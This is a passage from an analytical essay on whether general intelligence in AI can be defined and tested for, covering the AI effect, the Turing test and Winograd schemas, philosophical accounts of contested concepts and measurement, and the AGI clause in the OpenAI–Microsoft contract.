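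McDermott himself doubted that Deep Blue was very intelligent because it was too narrow. It couldn't recognise a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won, and he thought the essence of intelligence was breadth. This objection doesn't apply to people, since nearly all of them can do many things besides play chess. He called the machine "a little bit" intelligent, and compared denying that it thinks about chess to denying that aeroplanes fly because they don't flap their wings.

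Other writers turned to creativity. MIT Technology Review's *Intelligent Machines* called chess "far from the whole story" and cited Ada Lovelace, who argued in the nineteenth century that computing machines cannot originate anything. Her objection predates the first chess programs by about a century, so nobody invented it to discount Deep Blue. At least one commentary, *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, gave up the idea of a privileged place for humans instead of defending it, and concluded that the real loser was "our conception of ourselves as essentially homo sapiens".

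Hofstadter later said, as quoted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" He was complaining that the machine taught us nothing about how people play, though the remark sounds like a textbook case of the AI effect. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, distinguish human-level intelligence, which does as well as people, from human-like intelligence, which works as people do. Hofstadter cared about human-like intelligence, which Deep Blue lacked even though it played chess above human level.

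### The Turing test

In 1950, Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers would play his imitation game so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. He also expected people to be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". That would have been the opposite of the AI effect, because the meaning of "thinking" would have widened to include machines.

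Machines met Turing's mark about 25 years later than he predicted. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen gave each judge five minutes to chat with a person and a machine at the same time. The participants were students and paid online volunteers. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human, over the real person, 73% of the time.

GPT-4.5 had instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. When it didn't have those instructions, judges took it for the human only 36% of the time. The figure was 23% for ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, and 21% for GPT-4o, a modern language model, without a character to play.

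These comparisons are a good reason to give the pass little weight. GPT-4.5's score doubled when it played its character, though its abilities were the same. GPT-4o can write programs and explain court decisions, but it did no better than ELIZA, which can do neither. A five-minute chat with an ordinary judge apparently measures how well a system acts like a person, which a very capable system may not be trying to do.

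Unlike Deep Blue, GPT-4.5 had a wide range of other abilities. Someone who predicted in 1995 that a machine able to pass the Turing test could also translate, summarise and program would have been right about GPT-4.5. But the ELIZA comparison shows that the test is poor at identifying such machines. Critics such as Block, writing in 1981, had also doubted the test long before 2025, so they did not invent their doubts to deny GPT-4.5 credit.

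Scientific American says the pass "barely made the news" because people's expectations had shifted. Once AGI became the goal, machines were also supposed to solve doctoral-level mathematics, write prizewinning fiction and make fortunes on the stock market. Breadth had long been expected of general intelligence, but excellence at everything is a newer and much higher requirement. The charge of moving the target is fair here, because hardly any human can do all of these things, so they can't be requirements for general intelligence at the human level.

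### Winograd schemas

The AI researcher Hector Levesque proposed Winograd schemas in 2011 as a replacement for the Turing test that would not reward bluffing. Davis later helped him develop the proposal. Here is one of the best-known examples:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big. What is too big?
- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small. What is too small?

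Changing one word changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase, although the grammar stays the same. To answer, a reader seems to need the common-sense knowledge that an object must be smaller than its container. The designers tried to avoid questions that a program could answer by checking which words often occur together. A question about whether lions or zebras are the predators would be unsuitable, because "lion" and "predator" often appear together.

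Levesque and his colleagues thought anything able to answer such questions was very probably doing something we would call thinking if a person did it. At first the test seemed as hard as they had hoped. The best program in a 2016 competition got 58% right, not far above guessing.

Three years later, a language model passed the test. In *WinoGrande* (2019), Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues trained a model called RoBERTa on about 40,000 similar questions, and it answered about 90% of the original ones correctly. On new questions, chosen to make word associations less useful, it got 79% right, while people got 94%. RoBERTa was good at filling in missing words and choosing between options, but it couldn't hold a conversation.

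*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, a 2022 paper by Davis and several colleagues, treats the test's defeat partly as a lesson about using substitute tasks to assess intelligence. Two of them had helped design the test. The designers had said beforehand what ability a pass would show, and the first system to do well lacked that ability, so giving up the test was the right response.

A pass can be weak evidence about the machine that achieved it but better evidence about what its method might achieve later. RoBERTa, the model behind the 2019 result, had the same basic design as the large language models that followed, and within a few years those models could do far more than resolve pronouns. Deep Blue's chess methods led to no comparable advance. Ensmenger argues that they even drew researchers away from more general methods, so that computers got much better at chess but "increasingly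 no one much cared".

### If the word really meant that

Suppose "general intelligence" meant "what no test has captured". To show that someone had it, we would have to see her do something that revealed it. But anything she did could be made into a test, and would then no longer count, so nobody, human or machine, could ever be shown to have general intelligence.

Tesler's wording has milder consequences, because people would still count as intelligent as long as machines lagged behind them. But people would lose intelligence as machines improved, even if they hadn't changed themselves; for example, every chess player would have become slightly less intelligent when Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

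On either reading, the statement that AGI has not arrived would be true by definition, whatever machines could do, just as it is true by definition that no bachelor is married. It would therefore give people no reason to worry less about AGI or to stop hoping for it.

*Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (2024), a blog post, usefully points out that conventional usage determines what "intelligent" means. A friend of its author was impressed by language models but insisted that they were clearly not intelligent, which reminded the author of the old joke about AI. But the friend's opinion doesn't show that he used "intelligent" to mean whatever machines cannot yet do. He may just have thought that the models lacked something that people have.

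The way people generally use the word "intelligence" counts against the joke as a definition. If intelligence were whatever machines can't do, "machines may be intelligent one day" would be a contradiction. But enthusiasts and critics both understand the sentence and argue about whether it is true. Marcus agreed on a list of ten tasks with Brundage, which he could not have done if he thought a task would stop counting once a machine did it. Kamradt's criterion comes closest to the joke, because it involves looking only for problems that AI can't yet solve, but a machine could still meet it.

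A mistake in logic also makes the escape version seem more plausible. Every test leaves out some part of general intelligence, but it doesn't follow that there is a part every test leaves out. Every finite list of whole numbers leaves out some number, for example, but no number is missing from every list. Roitblat's claim that no explicit set of moves can describe general intelligence is plausible if it means that every list of moves is incomplete, but a list's being incomplete is no reason to think that the things on it don't belong there.

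### What early users meant by AGI

Early writers described the goal by what machines would be able to do, often before they had a name for it. According to *The Logic Theorist and its children*, Newell and Simon predicted in 1958 that the range of problems machines could handle would come to match "the range to which the human mind has been applied". Their prediction was clear, though far too optimistic about the timing.

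Scientific American traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to the physicist Mark Gubrud, who introduced it in 1997, and dates its popularity to the 2000s. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin helped spread it with their 2007 book *Artificial General Intelligence*. They admitted that "general intelligence" was not fully well defined, but thought it had a clear qualitative meaning. Roughly, they meant systems that have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems that were unknown to them when they were created.

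Under this description, an ability still counts after a machine has acquired it. A sceptic may even find the description too easy to satisfy. Today's language models solve complex problems in many contexts, and Astra learned to play games it had not seen before. It is harder to judge whether they have a "reasonable degree" of self-understanding. By this definition, someone could reasonably argue that the best current systems would have counted as AGI in 2007. Subasioglu and Subasioglu cite a paper in *Nature* by Chen and colleagues, who argue that leading language models already meet reasonable standards for general intelligence.

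Two years earlier, in 2005, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson had proposed a stricter definition. He wrote that real human-level AI would mean that machines could do most of the tasks people perform for pay. He wanted systems that could learn any of thousands of jobs, as people do. Judging by the evidence from legal work, current models don't yet meet that standard. So people who demand reliable work at whole jobs are applying an old requirement, though it is the stricter of the two.

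### Four weaker claims

Someone who says that general intelligence "resists definition" may mean something much less radical than the escape version. The phrase has at least four such meanings, and more than one can apply to the same term.

**No agreed definition.** Astronomers had no official definition of "planet" until 2006, though they had been studying planets for centuries. They disagreed about whether Pluto was a planet but agreed that Jupiter was. The 2006 definition settled where the boundary lay.

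General intelligence probably has a vague boundary, because breadth comes in degrees and no particular number of tasks makes a system general. The blog post on intelligence uses "water" as its example. There is no exact amount of minerals at which we stop calling something water, but we can still tell that a glass from the tap is water and a block of salt is not.

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that no single feature is common to all games. Ring-a-ring o' roses has no winner, for example, and patience has no opponents. Games have only overlapping similarities, which he called "family resemblances" because they are like the build, eye colour and walk that recur in different members of a family. "General intelligence" may work like this. One system might learn quickly and plan well, a second might plan well and know a great deal, and a third might know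 a great deal and adapt to surprises. We could reasonably call all three intelligent even if they had no one ability in common.

The philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced the idea of an **essentially contested concept** in 1956, with democracy and art among his examples. Two people may know exactly how a country is governed and still disagree about whether it is democratic, because one cares most about elections and the other about equality. More facts won't settle the disagreement, because calling a country democratic also praises it, and they disagree about what deserves the praise.

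The first three allow for obvious examples of general intelligence, and even people who disagree about what counts as a democracy can agree that an absolute monarchy isn't one. None of the four implies that an ability stops counting once somebody has described it.

### Is AGI essentially contested?

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) applies Gallie's idea to AGI and finds that "intelligence", and with it "general intelligence", has several of the features Gallie described. The term expresses approval, covers something with many parts and remains open to revision as new cases appear. Rival parties also know that others use it differently, and they exploit this. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether all sides recognise a shared exemplar, which is another of Gallie's conditions, and predicts only that better machines will not end the disagreement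 by themselves.

AGI best fits the criteria of having many parts and being open to new cases, but plenty of less disputed concepts meet those criteria too. It fits the criterion of expressing approval less well, because OpenAI would present AGI as an achievement, while someone who fears AGI uses the same word as a warning. The parties also differ in how aware they are of the dispute. Marcus argues explicitly about what the term should mean, whereas Huang offered no definition.

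Of Gallie's conditions, a shared exemplar is the one AGI is least likely to meet. Human beings are the obvious candidate, since nearly every definition of AGI compares machines with them, but LeCun denies that humans have general intelligence. Gallie also meant something that the rival parties all claim to carry on, as competing democrats may all claim to continue the same history of revolt against unelected rulers. People who argue about AGI aren't competing to carry on the human mind.

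Subasioglu and Subasioglu suggest that everyday language never gave "intelligence" a settled meaning, so the competing definitions may be answers to different questions that use the same word. We can test this by asking people to stop using the word. If one person says a model is AGI because it outperforms educated adults at many tasks, and another denies it because the model learns inefficiently, they may find that they agree on both points once they stop saying "AGI". By contrast, people who disagree about democracy would probably keep arguing without the word, because they want different things from a government.

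Aguilera Briones's own demonstration supports the simpler diagnosis, because the same evidence led to different verdicts on different questions. It tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, using evidence from 2024 and 2025 and several kinds of definition. Definitions based on performance supported the claim. Those based on human psychology or on learning new skills did not support it, and the economic ones could not settle it without data on how far machines had replaced workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone and acknowledges that other people still need to try the method.

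Some of the dispute would continue even if everyone stated their definitions, because calling a system AGI has consequences. Under an agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft revised in October 2025, some of Microsoft's rights depend on when OpenAI reaches AGI, and an expert panel must verify any announcement that it has. According to Subasioglu and Subasioglu, the companies' agreement reportedly defined AGI as the point at which OpenAI's systems generate over $100 billion in profits. That definition is precise, but a company could meet it with a very profitable system that lacked general intelligence in every sense discussed here.

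## Can a property without an agreed definition be tested for?

People can test for a property before they agree on how to define it, as long as they can recognise some clear cases and can find out when a test is wrong. Scientists measured temperature for more than two centuries before they could explain what it was. So the objection that a property can't be tested for without an agreed definition fails as a general rule. But thermometers had advantages that intelligence tests lack, and researchers disagree about how to test for intelligence without those advantages.

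### Thermometers before temperature

The philosopher Hasok Chang tells the history of temperature measurement in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). People first judged hot and cold by touch, which can mislead. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. Early in the seventeenth century, experimenters built instruments that showed how air or a liquid expands as it gets warmer. They trusted these instruments at first because the readings mostly matched what they felt. Later, when the readings and their hands disagreed, they trusted the readings.

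To put numbers on a temperature scale, early thermometer makers needed events that always happen at the same temperature, and they had to find them without a reliable thermometer. Boiling water, a promising candidate, got several degrees hotter in some vessels than in others. The temperature of the steam above the water varied much less, so in the 1770s a committee of the Royal Society in London recommended using the steam instead.

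The numbers between 0 and 100 were harder to set. Suppose we mark 0 and 100 on a mercury thermometer, an alcohol thermometer and a water thermometer, and divide the space between the marks evenly. When the mercury reads 50, the alcohol reads about 44 and the water about 26. To find out which is right, we would already need to know the true temperature, which is what a thermometer is supposed to measure.

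In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault avoided this problem by checking only whether thermometers of the same type agreed. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass differed by several degrees at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed closely even when he varied the density of the air, so he preferred them, though he had no theory of what temperature was. Around the same time William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature theoretically, based on ideal heat engines, and physicists eventually used his definition to correct the air thermometers slightly.

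Measurement changed the concept too. In the eighteenth century, the chemist Joseph Black showed that melting ice absorbs a lot of heat while the reading of a thermometer in it doesn't change. This meant that heat and temperature, which people had often treated as one quantity, were different.

AI researchers can use Regnault's method by checking whether two versions of the same test give a model about the same score, as the comparison of old and new Chinese riddles did. But the analogy with temperature may fail in several places. Mercury and alcohol thermometers differ on how much hotter one bath is than another, but they rank the baths in the same order, whereas two legal tests can rank Claude and Gemini in opposite orders. Objects left in contact also reach the same temperature, which gives experimenters a way to check any thermometer, and nobody knows of anything similar for intelligence.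 Finally, developers prepare their models for benchmarks, which has no equivalent in measuring the temperature of water.

### Intelligence as what the tests test

One way to avoid the problem is to define the property as whatever the test measures. In 1923, the psychologist Edwin Boring claimed that measurable intelligence is what intelligence tests test. This is a form of operationalism, the view that the meaning of a concept is the procedure for measuring it. Boring defended this definition as "the only point of departure for a rigorous discussion of the tests" (quoted in Joseph Chen, *On the universal definition of intelligence*, 2026).

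Boring had a good case, because psychologists in 1923 could all give the same test and compare results even if they never agreed on what intelligence is. But he didn't think any single test was enough. In his view, each test measures a common factor plus some special ability, and the special abilities roughly cancel out when we add up many scores. His argument therefore doesn't support inferring general intelligence from the LSAT alone.

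The main objection is that his definition gives every test construct validity, because it defines the property as whatever the test measures. The narrow student program that beat the human average on some IQ tests would then have had above-average intelligence. Similarly, if temperature were defined as whatever a mercury thermometer measures, Regnault's thermometers, made with different kinds of glass, would have measured several different temperatures, all of them correct.

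Chen adds that Boring's definition causes a problem even when it is applied to people. Average IQ scores rose by 5 to 25 points per generation, a pattern known as the Flynn effect. At 15 points per generation, people two generations ago would average about 70 by today's standards. Many researchers don't believe that intelligence itself changed so much, but they can't say so under Boring's definition.

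His claim was more modest than the slogan. He admitted that the definition was narrow, and he meant it to hold only until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it. Early users of thermometers also started with an instrument and revised their ideas later, and a starting definition of intelligence should be open to the same kind of correction.

### Replacing a vague term with a better one

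The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed a method for making such revisions in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He called it explication, and it means replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one for scientific use. He thought it made no sense to ask whether the replacement was correct, only whether it was satisfactory and better than its rivals. He judged a replacement by four standards:

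- *Similarity.* It can take the place of the old concept in most of its uses.
- *Exactness.* It has clear rules of use.
- *Fruitfulness.* It helps scientists to state many general laws.
- *Simplicity.* It is as simple as the other three standards allow.

In everyday speech, "fish" once covered whales and seals. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one that excluded them, which was further from everyday usage but much more useful. A new definition can also move too far from the ordinary meaning. Defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres would be exact and simple, but it would have nothing to do with what anyone means by the word.

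Joseph Chen uses Carnap's standards to compare six definitions of intelligence, based on IQ scores, complex problem-solving, maximising rewards, adapting to an environment, learning efficiently, and predicting. He finds IQ scores fairly exact, and very fruitful for people. They are less promising for machines, because an AI system is much easier to specialise than a person, and one with a high score may not do well at anything else. He prefers the definition based on prediction and extends it, defining intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the predictions.

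Researchers can test for a precisely defined property in place of "general intelligence" and let others judge whether that property was worth choosing. This is a strong answer to the objection that general intelligence has no agreed definition, because nobody has to agree on one before the test.

The usual reply is that the choice of replacement is still a matter of taste. Carnap's standards conflict, and he gave no formula for weighing them. Joseph Chen also concedes that we can judge only in the future whether a definition is fruitful, so his hope that the debate can now end seems premature. A benchmark could turn out to be unfruitful, like a quantity Carnap mentioned that psychologists had defined by an exact test. They found no laws connecting it to anything else and eventually dropped it.

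But some definitions will turn out to predict more than others, so the choice isn't only a matter of taste. There may also be more than one good replacement. When Carnap examined "probability", he concluded that people were using one word for two concepts, how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis and how often something happens in the long run. He thought no broader concept could cover both. Joseph Chen is looking for a single universal definition, but Carnap's example suggests that "general intelligence" might split, as heat and temperature did, into breadth of competence and efficiency of learning, which would each need their own tests.

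### Clear cases without a boundary

Another group of researchers thinks we can reach a verdict without an exact definition. Early in 2026, *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, two of whom are philosophers. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* gives extracts, from which one can reconstruct the argument:

1. We can recognise clear cases of general intelligence without an exact boundary. Humans have it and pocket calculators don't.
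2. We credit other people with it because of how they behave, talk and solve problems. No single test is decisive, but the evidence adds up.
3. We should apply the same standard to machines.
4. Current language models supply more evidence of this kind than we normally ask of a person.
5. Therefore, some current systems have general intelligence.

The argument starts from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. The evidence cited for its fourth premise is performance that exceeds what the Turing test requires and is in some ways comparable to that of human experts.

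In a blog comment on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argues against the third premise. He can tell at a glance that something in a grocery shop is fruit, but a glance would not be enough if he knew that many people had been working hard to make convincing imitations. Likewise, he thinks it is sound reasoning, not bias, to ask for more evidence from a machine that engineers built to produce humanlike answers. The LSAT results support him, because a person's score is evidence of abilities that a model with the same score may lack.

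Maudlin goes further and denies that any output, however good, could be enough by itself to show intelligence. He appeals to a giant lookup table, as Block did, and adds that language models prove that an unintelligent system with good output can be small enough to build. But whether language models are unintelligent is in dispute, so they can't serve as proof.

Daniel Story, another commenter, noticed a shift in the definition. The four researchers define general intelligence by what humans can do, but when critics object that a language model has no body, they call the objection anthropocentric. If the human range of tasks sets the standard, it isn't obviously biased to include tasks that involve movement. Will Conner thinks general intelligence may require forming new goals in unfamiliar situations. The researchers' answer is that an Oracle of Delphi that answered every question correctly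 would be intelligent without having goals of its own. Conner thinks this answer needs far more detail and argument. He also objects to their example of an alien without a body that communicates by radio, because people might call it intelligent without calling it *generally* intelligent.

Critics point out that children learn from far fewer examples than language models need. The four researchers answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year. This is a good answer if general intelligence is breadth of competence, but on Chollet's definition, we should be measuring how quickly each player learned. Appealing to clear cases therefore still requires choosing a definition.

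Clear cases also help least in judging something that resembles one of them in some respects and the other in the rest. Soon after the comment appeared, the leading models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether they can learn simple new games. The phrase "almost all" tasks allows for exceptions, but this is a serious one. Astra has since made that example out of date, which strengthens the argument, but the low pass rates on complete legal tasks still count against it.

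### Dropping the term

If the definition causes so much trouble, researchers could stop using the term. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) that the field should give up AGI as its guiding goal. They deliberately offer no definition of their own.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that when a goal is vague, nobody can say in advance which result would count against having reached it. Researchers can then run an exploratory experiment, find something impressive, and present it as confirmation of progress towards AGI. The shared term "AGI" also makes people who want different things appear to agree. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are somewhat sceptical even of ARC-AGI, which was meant to encourage new ideas, because in practice it gives companies another leaderboard to compete on. They recommend many specific goals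 instead of one general one, and want more communities and academic disciplines to help choose them.

They object to "AGI" because it attracts hype that makes it harder to see what a system can do, not simply because the term is contested. Privacy and fairness are contested too, and they accept that disagreement about privacy can be useful because it lets the concept adapt to new circumstances. They admit that better definitions of "AGI" might solve the problem of hype, but doubt that even a careful one could overcome the associations the word already has.

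This is a reason to choose other research goals, but it doesn't show that general intelligence can't be tested for. Even if researchers do choose other goals, executives will probably keep announcing AGI, and somebody has to be able to check the announcements.

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) proposes that we drop only the word "intelligence" from "general intelligence" and measure how general a model is. It separates three assumptions behind intelligence tests: that we want systems that do many things, that some fixed set of tasks represents intelligence, and that intelligence is a real property that explains success. It argues that we need only the first. If scores on different tasks are correlated because the tasks overlap, as Thomson suggested, then we don't need a hidden property called intelligence to explain the correlation.

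Their basic definition of generality is

*E*(*M*) = the average of *f*(*t*) over tasks *t* drawn from *Q*

where *f*(*t*) is model *M*'s score on a task, from 0 to 1, and *Q* is a distribution that fixes how likely each task is to come up. This is exact, and it allows for new tasks. But it requires somebody to choose *Q*, which is the difficulty Majumdar raised about AGI. It is also very close to breadth of competence, one of the ordinary senses of "general intelligence". In effect, Dhar and colleagues have produced an explication and given it a less provocative name.

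They also point out that two models can have the same average even if one fails only the hardest tasks and the other fails only trivial ones. They therefore arrange tasks by difficulty and offer a second measure, which is 1 divided by the spread of a model's successes along that scale. But this measure can give a weaker model a higher score. A model that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder scores eight times as high as a model that solves every task up to difficulty 4. The score therefore means little unless we also know how far up the scale the model gets.

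Their most useful result is that if we draw tasks at random from *Q*, the error in our estimate of a model's average score shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. If a model's scores typically vary by 30 percentage points from task to task, testing it on one task leaves an uncertainty of about 30 points, and testing it on nine reduces that to about 10.

Dhar and colleagues conclude that adding questions to each task reduces the error as fast as adding tasks does, but one of the error terms in their derivation depends only on the number of tasks, so more questions can't reduce it. A million LSAT questions would measure skill at the LSAT very precisely and still leave us unsure about everything else. This part of the specificity objection is sound, and it still applies after the change of name.

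### A contract that depended on the answer

For several years, the definition of AGI affected the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest early backer. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The companies therefore needed a way to decide when that had happened.

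Microsoft and OpenAI's 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter. A court might therefore have had to decide what counts as outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work".

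A 2023 agreement reportedly added a criterion that was easier to measure. According to the news site The Information, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Willison's excerpt mentions only this threshold, while The Decoder describes it as an addition to the older definition. A profit test alone would have been a very crude form of operationalism. Even as an extra condition, it would have excluded a generally intelligent system that made no money.

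In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI would continue sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032, even after AGI. In a joint statement in February 2026, the companies confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it had not changed, but they did not state the definition.

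Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft replaced these terms. OpenAI announced on 27 April 2026 that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products continues through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Microsoft published the same terms, and neither announcement mentions AGI or the panel. Willison infers that the clause is no longer in force, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports this as fact. The companies' statements show only that the announced payments and licence no longer depend on AGI.

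When Brockman said in September that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, his opinion had no announced effect on either. Under the October terms, a formal declaration by OpenAI would have sent the question to the panel, and the revenue sharing would have depended on its verdict. The experts would have had to answer yes or no based on uneven evidence, such as near-perfect play in unfamiliar games and frequent failures at office work.

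A contract that depends on general intelligence needs an exact boundary for it, because payments have to stop on a particular date. A researcher doesn't need an exact boundary to judge whether a test result is evidence of general intelligence. She can state which sense of the term she means and estimate how much more likely the result is if the system has that ability than if it doesn't.
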